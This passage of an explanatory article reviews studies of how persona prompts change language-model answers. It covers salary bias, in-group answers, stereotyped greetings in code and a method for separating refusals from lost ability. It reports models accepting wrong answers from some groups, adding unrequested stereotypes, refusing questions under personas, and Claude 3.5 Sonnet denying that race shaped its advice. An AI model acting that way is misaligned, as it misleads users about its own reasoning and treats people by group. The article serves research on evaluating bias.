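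The researchers collected 30 answers for each combination and compared pairs of personas. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Women often got lower suggestions than men, and refugees mostly got lower suggestions than expatriates. The researchers then combined the traits that had led to the highest suggestions into one persona and those that had led to the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

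A physics exam question supplies the quantities the model needs and limits the answer to four options. If the model assumes the persona is slightly less capable, it will usually still choose the same option. A salary question, however, leaves out the applicant's experience, current pay and other offers. The model has to make assumptions about these details, and the persona may be the only personal information it has. The answer can also be any amount of money, so even a small change in the model's assumptions can change it.

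The contrast between the exam and the salary task somewhat exaggerates this point. The exam assigned the persona to the model, while the salary task used it to describe the user. Each exam comparison also used 100 different questions, whereas each salary comparison used repeated answers to one prompt. If a model gives nearly the same salary each time, even a small, consistent difference will be statistically significant.

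In the study's third task, models judged whether a user's answer to an exam question was right. This task falls between the other two because the question has a fixed solution, but the model also has a person to agree or disagree with. Wherever results differed significantly by sex, models were more likely to accept an answer from a woman, even when it was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that training may have made models more agreeable toward groups that often face stereotypes.

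More recent models also show persona effects when a task has no fixed answer. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes 506 cases in which agents made different everyday choices under different personas, such as what to order for lunch or how to care for a child with a fever. In one case, only 25% of the personas from one ideological group completed the census online, while all the personas from the other groups did. Most of these biases appeared in GPT-5.4 and two other models. The auditors were looking for biased cases, so the count does not measure how common they are. Many of the choices would be reasonable for an individual. The problem is that the model makes the same choice for nearly everyone in a group.

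### Personas that choose their own group

The correct answer to a question can also be that the information is missing. Luz de Araujo and Roth used such questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of them, Maria and Paul often go to the gym together, and the question is "Who is weak?" The options are Maria, Paul and "undetermined," and only the last is correct.

When an ambiguous question involved the persona's own group, the model was more likely to choose the person from that group. Averaged over 18 personas, it did so 6.16 percentage points more often than with personas in general on negative questions, such as who is weak, and 13.24 points more often on the other questions. Its accuracy was 4.40 points lower on the negative questions and 8.59 points lower on the others.

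The same behavior made the models look less biased. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

Bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers that name someone) − 1]

The bias score is positive if the answers follow stereotypes more often than they contradict them, and zero if they do both equally often. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly answers "undetermined" 60 times, follows the stereotype 30 times and contradicts it 10 times. Its bias score is 0.4 × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.20. Suppose that with a persona, the model changes ten of its correct answers to ones that contradict the stereotype. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but the bias score also falls, to 0.5 × (2 × 30/50 − 1) = 0.10.

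All 18 personas ranked better for bias against their own group than for bias in general, and all ranked worse for accuracy. The Jewish persona had the largest change. On ambiguous questions that weren't negative, it chose a Jewish person 30.20 points more often, and its accuracy was 24.77 points lower. The White persona changed very little.

One possible premise is "I belong to this group, so the answer is probably the person like me." Favoritism alone can't explain the answers, because it would make a persona avoid its own group on negative questions. Perhaps the model just picks the option that repeats a word from its persona prompt. The models answered with a single letter, so there is no written reasoning to help decide between these explanations. When the question contained enough information, personas were on average slightly more accurate about their own group, which suggests that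 missing information let the persona influence the answer.

### Whether the written reasoning shows the premise

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can search this trace for faulty premises. *BiasTrace* (2026) defines the target as a trait or probability that the model attributes to a social group without justification from the context. One example would be assuming that a disability halves the hiker's speed.

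The assumption is explicit in some traces. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked six models to continue sentences such as one about a Muslim man who enters a convenience store with a backpack. In one test condition, 34.2% of the traces that ended in a stereotyped answer contained a supposed fact about the group as evidence, often in the language of statistics and "base rates." The group appeared in the question rather than in an assigned persona, but the reasoning has the same structure. The other two thirds of the traces with stereotyped answers contained no such step, so a search for explicit claims about groups would have missed most of those answers.

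*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) changes a biasing detail in the prompt, finds the cases where the model's answer changes with it, and checks whether and how the trace mentions the detail. In the hiker example, a trace might openly use the disability to lower the speed. It might instead include a statement that the disability is irrelevant and still end with 6 hours, or reach the wrong answer without mentioning disability. Only the first trace would identify the cause of the error. The study also found traces in which the reasoning correctly leads toward the right answer, but the final answer is different.

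*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely bias in reasoning traces correlated with bias in answers across five models. The correlation was below 0.6 for most of the 11 kinds of bias examined. Traces are therefore useful evidence, but a trace with no apparent bias doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer.

A model's written reasoning may reveal less about its stereotypes than about the cues researchers usually plant in experiments. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that a model can recognize and mention a planted cue but has more trouble putting into words the biases it learned in training. With a persona, the label is in the prompt, where the model can easily refer to it, but the assumptions attached to the label come from training. Sun and colleagues propose that personalized models make factual errors because their internal representations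 of a user's preferences and of facts become entangled. If they are right, a user profile could change an answer without the model writing down a false premise.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change the answer that researchers want to explain. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced a GPT model's average bias score from 0.413 to 0.130 and greatly reduced Claude's, but did not significantly change Gemini's or Llama's. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often amplified stereotypes, particularly on ambiguous questions. In the extra steps, a model can identify a persona as irrelevant, but it can also make more assumptions.

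A more direct test would be to edit the trace. In the hiker example, a researcher could delete the sentence that lowers the speed, let the model continue from there, and see whether it now answers 3 hours.

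## Stereotyped details added without being asked for

Suppose a user described as a Brazilian woman with one year of programming experience asks, in English, for a function that sorts a list. The reply contains correct code, but it opens with an unrequested "Olá", a remark that it is great to see more women in programming, and a warning that sorting can feel confusing at first.

In its greeting, the model assumes that she would like to be addressed in Portuguese, although she wrote in English. In its warning, it assumes that she finds sorting difficult, which isn't in the description. The second assumption only affects the tone here, but it would have become a faulty premise if the model had acted on it and written a simpler but slower function.

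### Markers in the programming study

The programming study by Gupta and colleagues measured such remarks across 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming competition problems labelled easy, medium or hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each attempted every problem 19 times, once with no description of the user and once for each of 18 described developers. The descriptions combine three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (man, woman and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years).

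Four of the researchers, one Spanish, one Indian and two Brazilian, read 200 replies and noted anything that seemed connected to the description. They settled on five types of marker:

- a greeting associated with a culture, such as "Namaste"
- at least four words in the user's supposed native language
- a mention of the user's nationality
- a mention of the user's gender
- a mention of the user's experience

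The researchers found no new types in another 60 replies, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the full set, marking each type as present or absent in the reasoning trace and in the final reply. Its agreement with the human labels rose from just over 80% to over 99% after they revised the labeling prompt four times. They don't say whether the 99% was measured on replies that weren't used to revise the prompt, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

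| Marker | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, reply | GPT-OSS, reasoning | GPT-OSS, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 19.2% | 65.4% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Native-language text | 9.9% | 32.5% | 1.4% | 25.3% |
| Nationality | 30.2% | 8.6% | 70.1% | 16.7% |
| Experience | 41.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Gender | 12.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 0.9% |

According to the paper's summary, markers appear in up to 65% of responses and 70% of reasoning traces. The first figure is for greetings in Gemini's replies, and the second is for nationality in GPT-OSS's reasoning. Both rates include the neutral condition, which produced almost no markers, so Gemini's greeting rate among replies to described users was closer to 69%.

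The 70% figure overstates the stereotyping because a trace that merely repeats the prompt's statement that the developer is from Spain counts as having a nationality marker. A greeting such as "Namaste" adds a detail that the prompt didn't give. It is a Hindi greeting, so using it for an Indian developer is a guess based on nationality, and many Indians have a different first language.

Gemini's replies contained an average of 1.77 markers for Brazilian users, 1.59 for Spanish users and 1.10 for Indian users. Men and women received about the same number, but non-binary users received half as many (0.89). Gupta and colleagues don't explain this gap. One possibility is that Portuguese and Spanish mark gender in many common words, so a model might stay in English when the right form is unclear.

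Markers became less common as problems got harder. Gemini's average fell from 1.61 on easy problems to 1.27 on hard ones, and the share of replies with no marker rose from 12.6% to 25.5%. In GPT-OSS, native-language text fell from 31.1% to 17.6%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models use more of their capacity to solve hard problems and less to adapt their style, though they don't test this. Many everyday requests are easy, so a study that used only hard problems would underestimate how often users see these markers.

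All of these rates come from the prompt format that produced the most markers in a pilot on 30 problems with one test persona, so a subtler format would probably give lower rates. The correctness results come from the same format, so they may not hold for a subtler one.

### Whether the code was less correct

Gemini solved 67.58% of the problems in the neutral condition and an average of 66.04% for the described users, a difference of 1.54 percentage points, or about 16 problems. Its accuracy was lower for all 18 described users, but only one drop remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 63.98% for the Indian non-binary junior developer. For this user, Gemini failed 78 problems that it had solved in the neutral condition and solved 40 that it had failed in that condition.

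Gupta and colleagues divide 40 by 78 to get an odds ratio of 0.51, which they misread as meaning that the code was about half as likely to succeed. The ratio describes only the 118 problems on which the two results differed.

The drop for all 18 described users is weaker evidence than it looks, because every comparison uses the same single neutral run. If Gemini happened to solve 16 more problems than usual in that run, nearly all of these users would seem to have received worse code. The researchers found no systematic differences between runs in their pilot, but it covered only 30 problems. A few more neutral runs would show whether the drop is real.

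The markers don't seem to explain the drop. The only user with a significant loss is both Indian and non-binary, and Gemini's replies to those two groups contained the fewest markers. Counting greetings would therefore be a poor way to identify who gets worse code.

GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.68% of the problems in the neutral condition and between 40.09% and 42.37% for the described users. All 18 gains, which ranged from 3.4 to 5.7 points, were statistically significant. It would be surprising if a model wrote better code because the user was described as Spanish, so the missing outputs are worth checking.

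### What the missing outputs do to the comparison

GPT-OSS failed to finish 3,928 outputs. The neutral condition had 275 of these, while the conditions that described a user had between 177 and 228 each, with an average of 203. The neutral count is so far outside that range that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Gupta and colleagues left these outputs out of their marker counts but evidently counted them as failures when measuring accuracy, since each accuracy figure is a whole number divided by 1,055 (387 ÷ 1,055 for the neutral condition). This favors the described users, because missing outputs give the neutral condition about 72 more failures.

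Leaving out the missing outputs gives a different comparison:

| Condition | Problems solved | Outputs completed | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, completed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 387 | 780 | 36.7% | 49.6% |
| Average described user | about 435 | about 852 | 41.2% | 51.0% |

The gap shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4. But this comparison probably favors the neutral condition a little, because it lost more outputs, mostly on hard problems, and the remaining set was slightly easier.

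The neutral condition would have had to solve about 48 of its 72 extra missing problems to match the described users. That is unlikely, since it solved only half of the problems it completed and most of the missing ones were hard. The described users therefore probably still have some advantage, somewhere between the two estimates.

Whether a missing output should count as a failure depends on why it is missing, although a user who receives no program is let down whatever the cause. The researchers retried failed outputs with higher length limits until the cost became too great, and they don't report how many retries each condition received. If the neutral condition received fewer, part of the gap comes from the retry procedure rather than from the model's response to a described user.

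### A study that asked for the guesses

Panda, Hari and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Who's Asking?*, report that models guessed users' demographic traits in up to 97% of cases. They asked eight open models questions about areas such as finance and healthcare. Each question had a neutral version and nine versions that each mentioned a type of disability. The models then guessed the user's gender, income, education, cultural background and location.

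The instructions told the model to "infer the author's demographics" by choosing one option in each category, such as low or high income. There was no "unknown" option, so a model could avoid guessing only by disobeying. The 97% therefore measures how readily a model followed this instruction, not how often models add such traits on their own.

The figure also comes from a single model, Qwen 2.5 72B, which guessed on 94% of the neutral questions as well. At the other extreme, Phi 4 Mini guessed on 15% of the neutral questions and 13% of those that mentioned a disability. For most models, mentioning a disability hardly changed how often they guessed.

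Mentioning a genetic or developmental disorder changed the models' income guesses. Qwen 2.5 3B guessed "low" for fewer than 5% of neutral questions, compared with 20.3% of questions that mentioned such a disorder. Llama 3.2 3B guessed "low" every time for the same disorders. A model could draw on an association between disability and low income without being asked, perhaps by suggesting only cheap hotels to someone who uses a wheelchair, but this experiment doesn't test that.

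### Whether users welcome such details

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of unrequested details. They gave 13 models a user profile and questions unrelated to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then added that it measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its explanation of the financial term "liquidity" with condolences, because the user had once inherited money from a grandparent.

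On the study's 100-point scale for avoiding irrelevant personal references, GPT-5.4 scored 86.3 with the profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. Without the profile, every model scored above 99. An OpenAI model assigned the scores and OpenAI's models did best, so the ranking warrants some caution. Wang and colleagues also call the inserted profile a "personalization prompt" but don't print its wording, which may have encouraged the models to use the profile.

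Personal context can evidently make a reply more useful without adding details such as condolences or crime statistics. Human raters found replies slightly more useful with the profile, scoring them 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 without any personal information. But they gave 3.8 to replies that drew only on past conversations, and those replies contained almost no irrelevant references (a score of 95.4).

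Tailoring answers to a user's identity is easier to defend when no single answer suits everyone. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven models to recommend universities and neighborhoods. When the prompt gave no hint of the user's race, the recommendations closely resembled those for White users. Ignoring race therefore isn't neutral here, and a user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want different suggestions. That defence fails for a sorting function, because the same correct program works for everyone.

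The models also changed their recommendations when users only mentioned something associated with a racial group, which is much harder to interpret as a request for different recommendations. Some of the changes relied on preferences the models had invented. When users had the same transport needs but wrote in different dialects, the models' sales pitches promoted buses and subways to Black users and car access to Asian users.

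Models also often failed to disclose this influence. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had affected its advice to Black users, the neighborhoods it recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the prompt contained no sign of race. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use identity only when the user wants it to, and should be open about it.

People in the same group also disagree about what is welcome. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang) interviewed 12 users of AI companions about characters with an assigned race. Some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected culturally distinctive replies. It also describes an earlier study in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard English, and some called a model's imitation of their speech "a mockery."

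### A test for personalization

To distinguish personalization from stereotyping, it helps to ask whether the user requested the detail, whether it is true of that user, and whether it changes the substance of the answer.

| Added detail | Did the user ask? | Is it true of this user? | Does it change the substance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Namaste" before correct code | No | Unknown | No |
| Crime statistics in an explanation of GDP | No | The job is, but the interest is a guess | No |
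| Historically Black colleges after "keep in mind, I am Black" | Probably | The race is, but the preference is a guess | Yes |
| Stress on bus routes because of the user's dialect | No | Unknown | Possibly |
| Advice to an autistic user to skip a party | Unclear | Unknown | Yes |

A detail is personalization if the user asked for it and it fits what they have said about themselves, but a stereotype if the model infers it from the user's group. Stereotypes can do more harm in advice than in a greeting, because a user can skip a greeting but may act on bad advice.

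Stereotyped details about the user are often the hardest to check, because a model rarely states the trait it has assumed. To measure these assumptions, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, wrote dilemmas, such as whether a tired employee should join coworkers for drinks, linked to 12 stereotypes about autistic people. They confirmed that models changed their advice when users said they had the stereotyped trait or its opposite, then replaced the trait with a disclosure of autism. If "I'm autistic" shifts the advice in the same direction as "I'm introverted," the model is treating the user as introverted without being told so.

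Across 345,000 replies from six models, disclosing autism led to more advice to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Some of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found this cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing, which is why the user's own wishes matter.

A detail that passes the test can still be inappropriate. For example, a user who once mentioned loving football may tire of football analogies, even though the preference is real. The benchmark *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also checks whether a model reveals private information in the wrong setting or keeps returning to the same preference. *OP-Bench* found that replies written with access to memories were more alike than those written without them.

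Adapting code to a junior developer is a harder case. The description gives the user's experience, but the model has to guess whether a beginner wants more explanation or simpler code. Gupta and colleagues accept that adjusting the depth of an explanation can help when it is done intentionally and openly. They measured Gemini's code with a maintainability index, which falls as programs become longer and more complex. The code scored 75.6 in the neutral condition, between 71.4 and 73.5 for senior developers, and between 65.8 and 70.1 for junior ones.

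The paper's abstract calls these differences negligible, but two are large by the paper's own thresholds. Longer code with more explanation might suit a beginner, although nobody in the experiment asked for it. Text in Spanish or Portuguese could also lower the maintainability index by making the file longer, without changing what the program does. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference in maintainability for any of the 18 users.

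## How to tell refusals and faulty assumptions from lost ability

Capability loss means a model can't produce the correct answer under a persona even when it attempts the question, makes no false assumption about the persona and gets repeated tries. A low score alone doesn't show this, because the model may have refused, reached its length limit before answering, or reasoned correctly from a stereotyped assumption.

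A persona prompt changes the text a model reads but not its parameters, which store what it learned in training. Any ability lost under a persona should therefore return once the researcher deletes the persona. The loss still matters to anyone who has to keep the persona, such as a game developer whose disabled character is supposed to know some history.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply psychologists' distinction between competence and performance to language models. Performance is how well a system does on a task in an experiment, and competence is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam performs badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of treating every failure by a language model as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight".

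They describe three kinds of factors that can hide competence, and each has a likely counterpart in persona studies:

- The task may demand an extra skill. In a study by Hu and Frank that they discuss, models often did better at grammar when the researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked which sentence was better. An instruction to stay in character and reply with a single letter could be a similar extra demand.
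- The model may have too little room to compute, as when a length limit cuts off its reasoning.
- Another process in the network may interfere with one that would have worked. A refusal habit triggered by "As a physically-disabled person" might do this.

Lost ability may be impossible to prove, because another hidden factor could always explain the failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a more practical standard, which treats capability as the probability that a model solves a given question. If the probability is close to zero, the model can't solve the question, and if it is above a chosen threshold, the model can solve it reliably. By this standard, a persona causes a capability loss if the model reliably solves a question without the persona but almost never solves it with the persona, or does no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test.

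Recent models seem to keep their abilities even when given a persona that would be expected to make mistakes. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and told them that such a student "may not always answer correctly." Real pupils got 68.7% of the answers right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. To bring the scores closer to the children's, Balog and Bakken had to make the model first extract a limited number of statements from the text, then answer from those statements alone.

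This test was easy for the models because the prompt contained the text, and a harder exam might give a different result. But if telling a model to act as a ten-year-old barely lowers its score, a large drop for "a religious person" probably has a cause other than lost ability.

### Splitting the gap into refusals and wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right with no persona and refuses none. With a persona, it refuses 250 questions and gets 480 of the other 750 right. Its score falls 22 percentage points, from 70% to 48%.

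Let r be the refusal rate under the persona, a0 the baseline accuracy, and ap the accuracy among answered questions under the persona. A refusal counts as an error, so the persona's overall score is (1 − r) × ap. The gap is then

gap = a0 − (1 − r) × ap = r × a0 + (1 − r) × (a0 − ap)

The first term estimates the points lost to refusals, and the second estimates the points lost to wrong answers. In the example, r is 0.25, a0 is 0.70 and ap is 480 ÷ 750 = 0.64:

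gap = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.175 + 0.045 = 0.22

Refusals appear to account for 17.5 of the points lost, and wrong answers for 4.5. The calculation needs only three numbers, so readers can use it even when a paper doesn't release the model's replies. But it requires a baseline without refusals, because otherwise a0 would already reflect some.

When refusals are very rare, the first term is close to zero. *HealMed* (2026), which tested models without personas on medical questions in nine languages, found refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. At a rate of 0.06%, refusals could lower a score by at most 0.06 points. *HealMed* also warns against treating differences in refusal rates as differences in capability, because refusal rates may reflect the provider's policies.

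### Matching the same questions

The formula assumes that the baseline would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. A researcher who has the replies can check this by looking up the baseline's result on each question. Suppose the baseline got 190 of the 250 refused questions right, and 510 of the 750 answered ones:

| Under the persona | Questions | Right without persona | Right with persona | Points lost |
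|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 250 | 190 | 0 | 19 |
| Answered | 750 | 510 | 480 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 480 | 22 |

Refusals now account for 19 points of the drop in accuracy instead of 17.5, and wrong answers account for 3 instead of 4.5. The split shifts by 1.5 points because the model happened to refuse questions that were easier than average. The baseline got 76% of them right, compared with 70% of all questions. The questions the model answered were slightly harder, so the fair comparison there is between the baseline's 68% and the persona's 64%.

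Selection can also make the formula overstate the loss from refusals. If the model had mostly refused difficult calculations, the baseline might have got only 130 of the refused questions right and 570 of the answered ones. Refusals would then account for 13 points of the drop in accuracy and wrong answers for 9, but the formula would still give 17.5 and 4.5.

Accuracy among answered questions can rise while the model's answers get worse. In a second version of the example, suppose the model got 540 of the 750 answered questions right under the persona. Its accuracy would be 72%, higher than the baseline's overall 70%, but the baseline got 570 of those same 750 questions right, or 76%.

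Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. They want to compare patients who would have stayed under either treatment, but each patient receives only one, so the researchers must estimate who those patients are. A language model can answer the same question with and without the persona, which makes the comparison much easier.

The matched comparison separates the effects of refusals and wrong answers, but the results still have to include the refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about bias tests that discard refusals before scoring. Llama 3.1 8B refused some groups' prompts more often than others', and a score based only on its answers would hide that difference. The evidence comes from one model and from datasets designed to provoke bias, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. In one contrast involving North Korea, the model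 may have been reacting to sanctions rather than nationality.

### What the changed answers show

Of the questions it answered both times, the model got 30 fewer right under the persona, but more than 30 answers changed. Suppose 60 went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right. The other 660 had the same result both times, with 450 right and 210 wrong.

McNemar's test uses only the 90 changed answers. If b is the number of changes in one direction and c the number in the other, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

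χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|60 − 30| − 1)² ÷ 90 ≈ 9.3

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the result would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 9.3 about 0.2% of the time.

A test that ignored the matching would probably miss this drop. If the 68% and 64% came from two separate sets of 750 questions, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the paired formula with the usual unpaired one on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

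By Kotawala's formula, a researcher would need about 580 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop when 12% of answers change, as they do here. With 99 questions and the same share of changed answers, the drop would have to be about nine or ten points for the same chance of detection.

The test also treats the questions as independent. Sixty errors mostly from one chemistry exam are weaker evidence of a general drop than 60 errors spread over many subjects. Kotawala compared neighboring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that the benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs, or six after he allowed for similarities within subjects. A study that tests many personas also needs a stricter threshold for significance.

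Even a clearly significant drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. Suppose human coders read the 60 replies that went from right to wrong and find a faulty premise in 25 of them. The other 35 have no visible faulty premise, but that isn't enough to attribute them to lost ability.

It would be premature to attribute the remaining errors to lost ability without checking control personas. Suppose the controls, which are reworded versions of "helpful assistant", turn an average of 32 of the same answers from right to wrong. The persona's total of 60 is only 28 higher, and faulty assumptions could account for 25 of those 28 errors. The other three could easily come from chance.

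Guessing alone could cause that many changes. If the model guesses at random on a four-option question, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. With 160 such questions, about 30 answers would change from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right.

The 35 remaining errors are some evidence of lost ability, though weak. The answers to some of the 25 questions with a faulty premise might have changed through wording alone. If 10 of them would have, wording explains only 22 of the 35 remaining errors, and 13 need another explanation. Coders should also read the replies that went from wrong to right, and a sample of those that didn't change, to see whether the same premise is just as common in them.

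A better way to test a premise is to supply it to the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives models that process both images and text the correct result of an earlier step, a corrupted result or no result, and measures how often they complete the next step.

The same method would work for the hiker who walks 12 km at 4 km/h. The researcher could keep the persona and add that the disability doesn't change the hiker's speed. If the model now answers 3 hours, the false assumption probably caused its error. If it still gets the answer wrong, that would be much better evidence of lost ability. The researcher could also remove the persona and give the false speed of 2 km/h, to see whether the premise alone leads to the answer of 6 hours.

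### The matched comparison in *Bias Runs Deep*

Gupta and colleagues made part of this comparison for five pairs of personas. They kept only the questions that ChatGPT-3.5 attempted under both personas in a pair, then compared the scores. The gap between the able-bodied and physically-disabled personas shrank, as expected with so many abstentions removed. But some large gaps remained, including the 39% relative drop in college mathematics from the Obama supporter to the Trump supporter.

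Both personas answered the same questions, so this drop can't come from one of them attempting harder ones. It could still be partly chance, because it comes from a single run on a short exam.

Suppose the drop was from 33 correct answers to 20. If 13 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, McNemar's statistic would be about 11.1, which is strong evidence of a difference. If 28 went from right to wrong and 15 went the other way, the scores would be the same but the statistic would be about 3.3, below the usual threshold. The paper gives neither count and judges significance using confidence intervals for individual scores, which don't account for the matching.

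The 39% seems unusually high given another table in the paper, which lists up to five datasets with the largest drops for each pair, averaged over nine runs and including abstentions. College mathematics isn't on the list for the Obama and Trump supporters, where the fifth-largest drop is 16.9%. One other pair has only three datasets listed, apparently because the table omits differences that weren't significant. So the average drop in college mathematics was probably either at most about 17% or not statistically significant.

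The 39% figure is also one of 120 results (five pairs of personas, each tested on 24 datasets), and Gupta and colleagues chose it as an example of a large drop.

The programming tasks may be better evidence of a real difference between these two personas. The Trump supporter scored 48.6% lower on 257 problems, averaged over nine runs. Few of that persona's errors overall were abstentions, though the paper gives no separate figure for programming. The model may have written worse code, or political commentary with no program to run.

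The matched comparison included no control personas, so it's unclear how much two neutral roles would have differed on the same questions. The released outputs should include nine replies to each question under each persona, so another researcher could check whether the model failed a question every time or only once.

### Checks that separate the explanations

A study can rule out several explanations for a drop with fairly simple checks:

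| Check | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Human-checked refusal labels | Has people read samples of the replies counted as refusals and as answers | Whether some wrong answers are really refusals, or the reverse |
| Separate counts for empty, filtered and truncated outputs | Records why each reply has no answer | Whether technical limits lowered the score |
| Control personas | Repeats the test with several versions of a neutral role | How many answers change through wording alone |
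| Forced answers | Requires a choice on the refused questions | Whether the model can still choose correctly |
| Repeated samples | Asks each changed question many times, with and without the persona | Whether the model fails consistently or failed once by chance |
| Persona removed | Asks again in a new conversation without the persona | Whether the model still knows the answer |
| Answer-key review | Asks qualified people to check the disputed questions | Whether a supposedly wrong answer is defensible |

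**Refusal labels.** Automatic detectors make mistakes, and a few missed refusals can change the conclusion. Suppose 15 of the 750 replies counted as answers (2%) are really refusals, and all 15 were counted as going from right to wrong. Removing them leaves 45 answers that went from right to wrong and 30 that went from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic then drops from 9.3 to 2.6, which is no longer significant. A human check should therefore include replies that the detector did not flag.

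Haq and Saldías had annotators check 504 replies, 42 from each combination of model, topic and detector result. The annotators did not see the study's other measurements, and they found no false positives. But they could see the prompts, including what users had said about their identity. In a persona study, it would be better to hide the statement of identity too. Equal-sized samples also give rare categories too much weight, so researchers have to adjust the error rates before applying them to the whole dataset.

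**Missing outputs.** A limit on reply length can make a capable model score poorly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) improved the results on 197 of 512 questions and worsened none. In another experiment, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 made almost no difference. If a persona makes a model write longer replies, the model could reach the limit more often than the baseline, even if it reasons just as well.

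*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for structured reasoning, reports how often each model's replies are cut off and how often they lack an answer. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was cut off in 99.2% of its replies when it used extended reasoning, so its near-zero score is weak evidence of how well it can reason. *ArgGYM* also calculates the success rate among replies that contain an answer, but uses it only to diagnose problems. That seems sensible, because the questions left after discarding incomplete replies may be easier than the full set.

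Rerunning incomplete replies with a higher limit recovers many of the answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) got valid answers in 341 of 408 such reruns. However, a model that gets a second try only when it is cut off may score differently from one that had the higher limit from the start. Persona studies should use the same limit and number of retries for every persona and the baseline.

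In the same study, a provider's filter rejected three requests about one question, and the study counted them as wrong answers. A filter that reacts to a word such as "Muslim" could block questions under one persona and allow them under another. The model would never see the blocked questions, so the missing answers would not be evidence about its ability.

Researchers also sometimes switch off a model's reasoning to get complete replies. In *Same question, different history* (2026), this raised GLM-5.1's share of complete answers from about 23% to about 95%. Switching off reasoning suited that study, which compared how models assign historical credit in different languages. In a study of ability, a higher output limit is usually better, because switching off reasoning could make the answers worse.

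Wording alone can produce statistically significant differences in a model's answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave models questionnaires about social attitudes, using both ordinary personas and control personas, which were paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Answers differed significantly across the ordinary personas in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, and across the control personas in 35. The size of the effect is more informative than its significance, because answers varied more across the ordinary personas than across the controls in every combination.

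Luz de Araujo and Roth compared accuracy across personas using Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. They found significant differences for every model and dataset. A significant result shows that some personas differ but doesn't identify which ones, so a claim about a particular persona needs a separate comparison.

Requiring an answer under the persona can help distinguish refusals from lost ability. In the constructed example, the baseline got 190 of the 250 refused questions right. If the model also gets about 190 right when required to answer under the persona, its ability is intact. Similarly, naming a suitable profession restored many of ChatGPT-3.5's answers, which suggests that it had not lost the ability to give them.

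A score of about 63 would be harder to interpret, because guessing among four options would produce the same result. The model might have lost access to the knowledge, or it might be playing someone who doesn't know the answer. The baseline prompt must also demand an answer, so that the persona is the only difference between the two prompts. Demanding an answer can also increase refusals in some models, such as Llama 2. For open models, the researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, much as Hu and Frank did with sentences.

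When a model is sampled 20 times on a four-option question, one correct answer is almost no evidence that it knows the answer. A model that guesses at random every time has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once but only about a 1.4% chance of being right ten or more times, so the success rate is the useful measure. On an open question, such as who invented the hovercraft, a single correct answer is usually enough to show that the model knows it.

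Suppose the researcher asks three of the 35 unexplained questions 20 times each, with and without the persona:

| Question | Right without persona | Right with persona | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
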